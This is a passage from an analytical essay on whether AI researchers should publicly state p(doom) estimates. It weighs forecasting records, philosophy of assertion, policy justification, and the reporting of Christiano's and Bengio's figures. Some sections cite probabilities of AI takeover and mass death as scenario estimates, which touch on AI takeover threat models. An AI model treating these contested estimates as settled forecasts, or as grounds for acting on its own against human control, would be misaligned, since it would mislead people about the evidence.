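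Alexander's best evidence that such numbers can be meaningful is Samotsvety, a team of forecasters whose 17% predictions come true about 17% of the time. If anyone refuses to call the team's figures probabilities, he suggests calling them "shmrobabilities" and using them in exactly the same way. But Samotsvety earned that record on questions with known answers, and the same skill may not carry over to AI catastrophe. Alexander accepts that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about elections or Mars, but he still thinks a number is the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

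Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, makes a more modest claim. He says that if nearly everyone put the chance of extinction between 10% and 90%, he would agree that p(doom) is a "dumb meme" and that arguing over 30% or 70% wastes time. But more than a third of his guests fall outside that range, some with figures near 0.1%, so he thinks the question yields about one bit of useful information. A bit is what someone learns from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. His estimate is about right for his own programme, because if a third of guests fall outside the range, learning which group a guest belongs to gives 0.92 bits on average. If only 5% fell outside it, the answer would give 0.29 bits on average.

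That one bit of information can explain much of a disagreement. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy writer Dean Ball on the programme, Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. Shapira thought this gap explained most of their disagreement about policy. If both men had called the risk "serious" or "worth studying", the audience might have kept looking for a difference in their political values. But Shapira's defence only requires a rough answer, such as "under 1%" or "somewhere between 10% and 90%", and doesn't justify a figure as precise as 99.99%.

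Kent himself provides the best objection to the argument from clarity. Intelligence analysts often know only that something is neither certain nor impossible, and Kent wrote that the "short and proper way out" is then to call it possible and give no odds. He also knew how hard this was. Officials would tell analysts that no one expected them to be exact, and that if they refused, the officials would have to ask someone who knew less. When the analysts once had to produce tables about weapons that did not yet exist, they printed a warning across them in red never to use the tables without the cautionary text. An expert whose interviewer wants a p(doom) is under similar pressure but can't attach such a warning to the headline. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy.

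Kent meant his rule for cases where the analyst cannot estimate the chances more precisely. An expert who has no idea whether the risk is one in a million or one in two should follow it and say "possible". Hubinger, however, believed the risk was above 10%. If he had written only that extinction was possible, he would have hidden the part of his opinion that made it alarming. For experts between these two positions, a wide range is more honest than a single figure or a bare "possible". Kent's analysts used ranges when they had to estimate something close to unknowable.

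Still, a number clarifies only the odds. The Yugoslav estimate gave vague odds for a definite event and date, whereas a p(doom) usually gives definite odds without specifying the event or the date. Fischhoff notes that people understand the "70%" in a rain forecast well enough, but many are unsure whether it means rain for 70% of the day, rain over 70% of the area or a 70% chance of rain at a weather station. Anyone who gives a p(doom) for the sake of clarity therefore also has to say what would count as doom, and by when.

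### Division of labour

The fourth argument is that experts should supply the probability and leave the decision about what to do to the public and its representatives. On this view, a sensible decision about a danger depends both on how likely it is and on how much people stand to gain or lose. AI researchers know more than most people about the likelihood, but they have no special authority over the gains and losses. When they announce that AI is "safe enough", or that everyone must stop building it, they combine their estimate of the likelihood with their own judgment of what people stand to gain or lose.

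This argument grew out of a dispute in the philosophy of science. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't keep ethics out of their work. Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept one. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how unlikely an uncontrollable chain reaction had to be before the Manhattan Project scientists would set off the first atomic bomb.

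Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted much of this reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. If accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, he argued, then scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and report probabilities. He gave the example of a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. Someone who weighs costs and benefits should use the vaccine if

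P(safe) × benefit > P(unsafe) × harm.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the batch is 98% likely to be safe. If a bad batch would harm the monkey ten times as much as a good one would help it, the vet needs a probability of safety above about 91% and should use the batch. If a bad batch would harm the child a thousand times as much as a good one would help, the doctor needs more than 99.9% and should refuse. A scientist who declared the batch "safe" or "unsafe" would lead one of them to the wrong decision, but the 98% figure lets both decide correctly. Similarly, two senators who both accept a 10% chance of catastrophe might vote differently on a ban because one expects AI to cure more diseases or is more willing to gamble.

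Rudner had already answered an earlier version of this idea. He wrote that a scientist who concludes that the probability is 10% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 10%. The scientist must have decided that the evidence for this hypothesis was strong enough, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including ones about probabilities. He admitted that Rudner's objection was among the most serious to his view, and possibly fatal.

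Jeffrey has a point, because a person can be 10% confident of something without having decided to be, but anyone who announces a figure in public has to choose what to say. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by looking at the form in which they have to report their results. On Kent's chart, for example, an analyst who believes that the chance of an attack is 16% finds no phrase for it, because "almost certainly not" stops at 12% and "probably not" starts at 20%. The analyst has to round up or down, and the sensible choice depends on whether a false alarm or a missed warning would be worse. AI researchers make similar choices when their belief is vague, somewhere between 5% and 20%, and an interviewer wants one number. They also choose which event to put a number on. Lambert thought that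 attacks on critical infrastructure deserved more discussion than extinction, which is partly a judgement about what is worth people's attention.

These choices make the division of labour less tidy than Jeffrey hoped, but a senator who hears "about 10%" can still apply their own view of what risks are acceptable, even if the researcher rounded up from 8%. They couldn't do that if the researcher only called the risk "unacceptable", because they couldn't separate the researcher's estimate from the researcher's values.

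A larger problem is that Jeffrey was writing about probabilities that the evidence supports. A scientist who had tested a sample of vaccine would have grounds for the 98%, and a second scientist with the same sample should reach a similar figure. Jeffrey noted that the most influential statisticians of his day thought there were often no reasonable grounds for giving any number. Carlsmith and Soares used the same six steps to estimate the risk from AI and reached 5% and 77%. A senator given only one of those figures would have learned mainly which of the two was advising. This argument depends more than the other three on the estimates being reliable.

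### Answering when asked and speaking up unasked

A duty not to conceal an estimate is weaker than a duty to volunteer one. An expert meets the weaker duty by avoiding false impressions and by either answering direct questions honestly or openly declining to answer. The stronger duty would require the expert to announce a figure unprompted.

Candour supports only the weaker duty. A researcher who publishes technical papers and never discusses catastrophe in public hasn't misled anyone about its probability. The argument from clarity applies once someone has decided to say how likely a catastrophe is, and the argument from the division of labour applies to experts advising people with decisions to make. By these standards, Hubinger was free to post his figure and say it was his own, and he would have done nothing wrong by staying out of his colleague's thread.

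The argument from consent goes further and requires builders to volunteer their estimates, because people can't ask about a danger they don't know exists. Fischhoff points out in Issues in Science and Technology that powerful decision-makers can insist on clear answers from the experts who serve them, while the general public "can only hope for better service". A senator can demand a number from an AI company's head of safety at a hearing, but most people can't. If builders owed the figure only to those who asked, most of the people who bear the risk would never hear it. A company could meet this obligation by publishing its researchers' estimates with their definitions, time frames and reasons. No individual employee would then need to post a personal figure on social media.

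## The case against giving the public a personal number

Critics who want experts to keep their p(doom) to themselves mainly complain that other people should not rely on a number with so little support. They rarely accuse the experts of insincerity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that if two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask to see the evidence. Like Valentine, they think people trust percentages too readily, and so forget to ask for evidence when the subject is AI.

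### Past cases, models and judgement

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: by counting past cases, by reasoning from a model of how the event comes about, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Estimating a probability by counting similar past cases works well for car insurance, where choosing different comparison drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. This is harder for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that no country had left the eurozone by 2015, but that forecasters could still compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations or forced currency conversions. For AI catastrophe, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main uncertainties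 are whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it, and that none of these events provides evidence about either.

A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to how often large ones occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. These methods work because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, that doesn't help anyone estimate the chance of losing control of such an AI.

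The remaining basis for a number is judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts) put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor were most struck by the reasons the participants wrote down. One was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. They didn't object to such speculation, but they didn't think it made the forecasters' hunches any better than anyone else's.

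A good forecasting record, such as Samotsvety's, doesn't show that a forecaster's probability of AI catastrophe is right either. Having predicted several elections correctly would not make someone's announcement of an alien landing more believable. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, makes a similar point about people at the leading AI companies. Many of them bet early on AI and have forecast its abilities better than he has, but he doesn't think this makes them right about what comes next.

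Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's record can't reveal a tendency to overestimate very rare events, the error that matters most here. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of everything they are asked about. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even for a one-in-a-million event. The two answer different questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. G's minimum, ε = 0.01, affects only one question in a hundred and makes little difference even there. On the logarithmic score, a standard way to grade forecasts, G's average is worse by an amount on the order of ε², which is tiny compared with the effect of luck. It would take on the order of 1/ε⁴ questions, or about a hundred million, to give F a 95% chance of coming out ahead. On the Brier score, which is based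 on squared errors, it would take on the order of 1/ε⁶, or about a trillion.

Their calculation shows that an overall score is a poor test, but they go too far in calling the error undetectable, because someone could test the long shots separately. A forecaster who gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events should expect about three of them to happen. If the forecasts are right, the chance that none happens is only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so seeing none would suggest that the forecaster tends to overestimate. It still wouldn't show that the forecaster was wrong about AI, because the 300 events would not resemble it. Their argument therefore depends more on the lack of similar cases than on the statistics of rare events.

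They suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who work on AI safety can show commitment to the cause by giving a high p(doom). In a footnote, they accept that forecasters might also have reasons to estimate too low, but they set these aside because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict others' freedom.

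### From government policy to public speech

Someone who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't owe anyone a reason. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that acts on a forecast does, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. A probability can justify a restriction only if the government can explain it to the public, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster.
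3. Nobody can give such an explanation for any particular p(doom).
4. Governments should therefore not restrict people on the strength of a p(doom).

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. The ban would take something valuable from the people and companies who use such models, and they could fairly ask why. Errors in the estimate that look small can also matter a great deal. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. A government might halt AI development over the larger figure but not the smaller, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can tell which is closer to the truth.

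None of this implies that experts should keep quiet. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they are not asking forecasters to stop publishing, and that policymakers are responsible for not misusing the results. They ask only that forecasters clearly explain the process and evidence behind a forecast. Hubinger's post lacks that explanation, but he could have added one and kept the number.

The conclusion that experts shouldn't state a p(doom) in public depends on two further claims. The first is that a figure given to the public will influence policy without its explanation. This is plausible. Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments when he asked the British prime minister for a treaty, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. The second claim, that the speaker is partly to blame when this happens,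 is weaker. Voters don't have to justify their opinions the way governments have to justify laws. If experts told voters only what could justify a law, voters would hear very little about any new danger until it was well understood.

The same premise, that nobody can estimate the risk, would also rule out reassuring the public. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader asked in the comments how they could be confident of this, given that premise. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that do some good even if the danger is negligible, and the same reader asked whether policies shouldn't also do some good if the danger is high.

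Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger, because the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Neither group had many launches to count. Price argues that risk managers often have to rely on rough and disputed judgements like these, because doing nothing is also a choice. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI.

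Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on the freedom of the people a government would restrict, and Price on the lives that would be lost if the danger were real. Price seems right that weak evidence of an enormous danger is a reason to investigate it, and that ignorance is no reason to call AI safe, but neither point supports any particular figure. One objection to Price's principle is that it would let anybody block anything by claiming a tiny chance of a vast disaster. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, but those are the same expert estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor say have no basis.

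### Whether sincerity is enough

Suppose a man at a station believes, on a hunch, that the last train has gone, and tells a stranger so. He is sincere, but the stranger can still complain that he had no business saying it. Philosophers have proposed rules for assertion that sincerity alone doesn't satisfy. *Norms of Assertion* summarizes the best-known one, from Timothy Williamson, as the rule that people shouldn't say what they don't know to be true. Rival rules listed in *no norm of assertion* include one that requires the statement to be true and another that requires the speaker to be justified in believing it.

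Hubinger doesn't know that AI will kill everyone, but he wrote only that he personally thought the chance was over 10%. If that only reports his own state of mind, he presumably knows it is true, and it passes even Williamson's test. The objection therefore works only if a stated probability is also a claim about the world.

The philosopher Sarah Moss defends a view of this kind in her book *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018). As Greco, in *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss*, explains it, believing that it will probably rain just is having a fairly high credence in rain. Someone who says "it will probably rain" is inviting the listener to share that credence. Moss represents what the sentence expresses as a set of probability assignments, in this case all those that give rain a probability above, say, 0.5. On the same approach, "there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill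 everyone within the next decade" expresses the set

{P : P(AI kills everyone within the next decade) > 0.1}.

Moss argues that a probabilistic belief can amount to knowledge, and that people should assert it only when it does. A lucky guess isn't knowledge, so on this view a researcher who settled on 10% because it sounded about right would be wrong to assert it, however sincerely.

It may seem odd to call a probability true or known when AI will either kill everyone or not. Easwaran (2018) raises this worry in a review of Moss's book *Probabilistic Knowledge*, using the example of a restaurant that is "probably to the left" when it is in fact on one side or the other. Moss's answer is roughly that calling the statement true just expresses the same high credence again. People who state different probabilities can still contradict each other. Nobody can coherently accept both Carlsmith's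 5% and Soares's 77%, so nobody can credit both men with knowledge.

Moss also allows for people whose credence is not a single number. Greco takes seriously the possibility of having grandchildren who live past 200, but would find it very hard to say how likely that is. Suppose an AI researcher is similarly unsure, and no figure between 2% and 30% seems clearly wrong. On Moss's account, this researcher believes that the chance is between 2% and 30% and could say so, but doesn't believe that it is 10% and so shouldn't say that. Easwaran notes that Moss lets people speak loosely, as when someone says a meeting starts at three and means about three. But the range from 2% to 30% is too wide for "10%" to be a loose way of stating it.

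Other critics question the basis for an extinction figure. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, accepts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Coxon was in a position to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. But he sees less reason to credit them with non-technical expertise. To kill everyone, an AI would have to win something like a war against humanity, and he thinks the people predicting this know nothing about how wars work. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, responded to Hubinger's figure with "But okay, how?" An alignment researcher may know a great deal about whether AI systems will do what people want, but a probability of extinction also depends on weapons, disease and how governments would respond.

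Defenders of stating a number can reply that the standard for asserting something varies with context. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*, some philosophers think a speaker needs knowledge in some contexts and only justified belief in others. An expert who says "my guess is 10%" has told listeners to expect less than knowledge. *Norms of Assertion* adds that all sides allow people to break the rule when someone's life is at stake. A person who smells smoke in a theatre should warn the audience without waiting to find the fire. But they only have to say that there may be a fire, so the exception defends warnings better than it defends percentages.

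The rule also applies to people who deny the danger. Marcus told readers not to worry about AI killing everyone by 2030, and Lambert said the probability of complete extinction was too low to be worth discussing. Neither gave a percentage, but both made claims about probability. Marcus's main reason was that he had never seen anyone explain convincingly how a superintelligence would kill every last human. That is a fair reason to lower the probability of extinction, but it doesn't show that it is close to zero. Hamiel quotes a study by the research organisation RAND that could not show that AI was definitely an extinction threat in any of its scenarios, but could not rule it out either. If nobody has adequate grounds for saying 10%, that alone doesn't justify a confident denial.

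### Warnings without evidence or a remedy

In September 2026, a friend asked Emily Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, for her thoughts on "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". Forlini thought Coxon had left the second part unanswered. He named no project to shut down, proposed no law, and published no emails or other examples of managers ignoring warning signs. He directed his appeal mainly to other researchers at AI companies. She concluded that he was "more likely to create anxiety than change".

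She quoted two other journalists who agreed. Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted the result would be "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon wasn't really a whistleblower, because he had revealed nothing about either company that wasn't already public.

The engineers who warned about *Challenger* gave the kind of warning these critics wanted. Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues said that a rubber seal in the booster rockets could fail in cold weather, and they recommended delaying the launch. A manager could check their reasoning and act on it. Hubinger's post gave a probability without explaining how the catastrophe might happen or proposing a response, so a reader who believed it could do little except worry. How much distress such statements cause is a separate, empirical question.

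But this is mainly a criticism of Coxon's and Hubinger's posts as warnings, and the number is only a small part of it. Forlini's complaint was mainly about Coxon, who gave no probability. Deleting the 10% would not give readers anything more to do, but a researcher could keep it and answer the criticism by adding evidence and a proposal. The critics also expected different results. Forlini feared that nothing would change, while Lorenz feared that governments would act badly. Within days, Sanders had invited senators to a briefing, so the warnings led to some political activity, whether or not it was useful.

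It also seems too much to require a remedy from everyone who reports a danger. The person who notices a problem may not be able to solve it, and an alignment researcher has no special skill in drafting laws. Forlini didn't want insiders to stay silent either. She thought Coxon's lack of detail might make it easier for others to speak, because they would feel less pressure to prove everything first. It is more reasonable to ask for evidence than for a remedy, at least where the speaker has some and can lawfully share it.

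### Attention to nearer harms

Lambert calls it useless to estimate the chance of annihilation and would rather people debated nearer disasters. Marcus worries about harms that AI is already causing and about power concentrating in a few companies. He argues that a decade of talk about doom has made those companies richer, because investors hear that AI could kill everyone and conclude that it must be powerful. He objects specifically to talk of extinction. A month later, he was warning that AI would lead to deaths and that letting companies regulate themselves was not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

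*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the claim that extinction talk crowds out other problems into several parts and questions each. Even if talk of extinction and investment in AI rose together, the success of ChatGPT may have caused both. And if the talk did raise investment, anyone making the claim would still have to show that the extra money made people less likely to deal with present harms.

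In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction from AI makes people care less about its other harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

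Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The adjusted P value estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, corrected for the testing of many hypotheses. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

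| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
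| Seriousness | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes is in the direction critics predict. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment, whose result is consistent with a fall of about 0.2 points at most. In every group, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

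This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction leaves them less worried about job losses. It is less informative about p(doom), because the experiments didn't compare existential-risk headlines that gave a percentage with ones that didn't. Participants also read the headlines once, while the coverage of Coxon and Hubinger lasted for days. Marcus's complaint is about where investors put their money, which a survey of the public can't measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding or to regulators' attention.

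Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, rejects the prediction of extinction as firmly as Marcus does, but thinks it may help the movement against what technology companies are already doing. Price sees no need to choose between present harms and the risk of extinction, since governments will have to regulate both and rules made now may limit what they can do later.

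### If nothing happens

Some people fear that experts who give odds of extinction will lose the public's trust when extinction doesn't happen, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The public may treat the experts like the boy even though, unlike him, they aren't lying. If Hubinger is right that the chance is a little over 10%, there is a nearly 90% chance that people will be alive in September 2036 and able to say he was wrong. If the risk were 10% in every decade, humanity would have a 59% chance of surviving the next fifty years (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), so an expert who repeated an accurate warning every ten years would more likely than not look mistaken all that time. The public might also lose trust in colleagues who warn about cyberattacks.

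People who drew this conclusion would be making a mistake about probability. Imagine someone who thinks it equally likely that the risk for the decade is 10% and that it is 0.1%. Survival has a probability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.999 in the second, so after a safe decade they should give the 10% view a probability of

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 0.47.

After a decade without catastrophe, someone who had given Hubinger's estimate a 50% chance of being right should lower that chance only to 47%. If the choice had been between estimates of 95% and 0.1%, the same calculation would lower their confidence in the 95% estimate from 50% to about 5%. A safe decade would therefore be strong evidence against somebody who had called catastrophe nearly certain within that period, but very weak evidence against Hubinger.

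Experts can't rely on the public to do this calculation, but it is still a reason to include a number if they warn people at all, as the flu experts did with their 10%. Coxon gave no number and will have none to point to in 2031. However, a number protects the expert who gave it only if people remember it correctly, and some headlines misreported Hubinger's within days.

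## The case for stating the risk in another form

Many of the people who most fear AI also dislike p(doom), a single number for the probability of AI catastrophe. They want experts to share their judgement in a more informative form, such as separate probabilities for separate outcomes, the reasoning behind an estimate, or a range. One practical objection is that all of these take longer to say than "10%", so an interviewer or headline writer will cut the answer down to one number anyway.

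### King's and Yudkowsky's objections

King wants to reduce the danger from AI, and he advises others with the same aim to stop using the term "p(doom)" entirely. He thinks "doom" is ambiguous and that p(doom) is a poor way to persuade people. Most listeners find both explicit probabilities and the claim that AI will kill everyone strange, so he expects people who hear them together to reject both. He points out that campaigners warned the world about nuclear war, asteroids and climate change while mostly keeping their probabilities in academic work. King would tell a general audience that "we're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology". He would give numbers only to listeners who understand probability, and only for a precisely described event.

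Coxon used nearly the same phrase in September 2026, and far more people saw his post than saw Hubinger's percentage. But Hubinger gave his percentage in a reply to Coxon, so the difference in audience is weak evidence about which wording works better. Axios wrote that the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger had backed it, though that could be because of his job rather than his percentage.

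A reader of King's post objected that calling AI "risky" invites the reply that every technology is risky and people are still here. The reader saw no way to answer that without probabilities. King accepted that speakers might then need probabilities, but thought it better to let the other side bring them up.

King also complains that p(doom) has become a badge of membership. People who worry about AI celebrate when someone powerful uses the term, and their opponents dismiss them all as "doomers". The same reader replied that believing AI may well kill everyone is a far stronger badge. That seems right, so dropping the number would probably do little to make the debate less tribal.

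Yudkowsky's p(doom), over 95%, is one of the highest on the published lists, but he wishes people would stop trading such figures. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on LessWrong, reproduces his reasons in full. He thinks a useful probability would depend on what people do about the danger, and that two people with the same number may have completely different ideas about how AI works. He also thinks few people have the calibration training needed to state such a number meaningfully, and that forcing a vague intuition into a percentage may distort it. In practice, he thinks, the number serves as "some sort of weird astrological sign". He had already written in 2008 that "Numbers should come from numbers", advising against turning non-numerical reasoning into probabilities.

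Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction. Someone who answers "a treaty that halts the training of larger models" tells listeners about both the danger and a remedy, and Forlini found the remedy missing from Coxon's warning. But readers of the post found the question hard to use, because it is unclear whose policy is meant and several measures might work only in combination. One reader asked whether a policy that left a 10% chance of extinction would count as preventing it, or whether the chance had to be 1% or zero. Answering that requires the probabilities that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

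### Probabilities that depend on what people do

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of Yudkowsky's book, recommends giving several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. Suppose two researchers both give 50%. One thinks the danger is the same whether or not governments sign a treaty on superintelligence. The other gives 90% without a treaty and 10% with one, and thinks a treaty is as likely as not (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5). A politician deciding whether to negotiate would want to know this difference but couldn't learn it from the 50%. The website also warns of a self-fulfilling prophecy. If experts think people could prevent a catastrophe but won't, and the public takes them to mean that nobody can, people may stop trying.

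PauseAI's list of p(doom) estimates, for example, gives 40% for the group's founder, Joep Meindertsma, with a note that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". His probability of doom if nobody pauses must therefore be much higher.

The LessWrong post suggests that people should at least separate their overall estimate from their estimate for a world that builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. One reader objected that developers will use different techniques by the time they can build superintelligence, so the second estimate could greatly overstate the risk. The reader also predicted that people would keep quoting that estimate as a forecast of what will happen on the current course.

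The size of that error depends on how likely the condition is. If catastrophe can happen only when the condition holds, then

quoted figure ÷ overall probability = 1 ÷ P(condition).

A journalist who drops the "if" from a conditional estimate makes the figure 1.25 times too high when the speaker thinks the condition is 80% likely, and ten times too high when the speaker thinks it is 10% likely. An expert who expects to be quoted should therefore choose a condition that will probably come true.

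### Separate figures for separate outcomes

In April 2023, Christiano quoted some probabilities on the podcast *Bankless* and saw people misinterpret them, so he published a fuller list. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Event | Probability | How it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that people build, 7% by AI that those systems build later |
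| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through takeover, 9% through other causes such as war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without takeover, 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

About half of his 22% for takeover comes from cases in which most people survive. His 20% is for the death of more than half of humanity, which is easy to misreport as "extinction".

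Christiano told readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. One reader suggested that he report his average answer and the range his answers usually cover, instead of that day's answer. Christiano also wrote that only one of his figures, the 15%, was really related to his job. He didn't recommend deferring to that figure, and definitely not to the others. This helps listeners, who can't otherwise tell which part of an expert's estimate draws on the expert's field.

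When a reader pressed him, he also estimated that the 15% would be more like 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover. But he called "no effort" a seriously ambiguous condition, because it is hard to separate government policy from what companies would do voluntarily.

Six days after Christiano published the list, *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'* (Cuthbertson, 2023) reported the largest figure on it, which matches the "50-50 chance of doom" he had mentioned on the podcast. On the same day, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) used another figure from the podcast, his estimate for a takeover in which many or most people die. Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021, before it launched ChatGPT. Readers of the two headlines could easily have thought that two experts were disagreeing.

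Separating the outcomes therefore didn't prevent a bad headline, but it did help more careful writers. Bove's full headline named the takeover and the deaths, and *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* prints Christiano's 20% and 46% with a description of each event. Leaving out numbers might not have protected Christiano either. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post in which Carlsmith shared his estimate, recalls that Christiano's 2019 essay on how AI might go wrong led journalists to conclude that the risk of a sudden or violent takeover was fairly low.

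### Showing the working

Bengio gave three guesses along with his figure of about 20%. The first row of the table shows those guesses, using 80% for his "more than 50%", and the other rows use different numbers.

| Change | Human-level AI | Turned against humanity | Defence fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| All ten points lower | 40% | 70% | 40% | 11% |
| All ten points higher | 60% | 90% | 60% | 32% |
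| Middle guess barely above half | 50% | 51% | 50% | 13% |
| Middle guess certain | 50% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Human-level AI nearly certain | 90% | 80% | 50% | 36% |

Changing any one guess by ten points moves the result by at most four points, but changing them all in the same direction can nearly halve it or raise it by more than half. Bengio's phrase "more than 50%" on its own allows a result anywhere from about 13% to 25%. A bare 20% is just as sensitive to the same guesses, but listeners can't see that, so the sensitivity is no reason to hide the working.

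Showing the working also helps people update an old estimate. Bengio gave his in 2023, and in January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his latest research pointed to a technical solution. Suppose a reader responds by halving the middle guess to 40%, but raises the chance of human-level AI to 90% because of recent progress. The result is 18% (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5), almost the same as before, even though the reader now expects the technology much sooner and thinks it much less likely to turn on people. Yudkowsky's complaint that people can give the same number while holding different ideas therefore also applies to one person's estimates at different times.

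Breaking an estimate into many steps can also make the risk seem too low, especially if people overlook other routes to the same disaster. For example, ten steps that each seem 80% likely multiply to 11%.

Journalists can shorten Bengio's answer without doing much harm. ABC News printed his guesses, while *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes only the 20%, which is a fair summary of them.

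By 2026 Bengio was also stating a threshold. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that "even a 1% chance" of something going very badly was unacceptable to him. This commits him only to a judgement about how much risk people should accept, so critics can't call it a made-up forecast. But the argument from the division of labour would leave that judgement to the public, and a careless headline could turn the threshold into an estimate of 1%. The press can misreport even an answer with no number in it. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls a 2023 BBC headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, and writes that he never made that statement to any journalist.

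### Hinton's two figures

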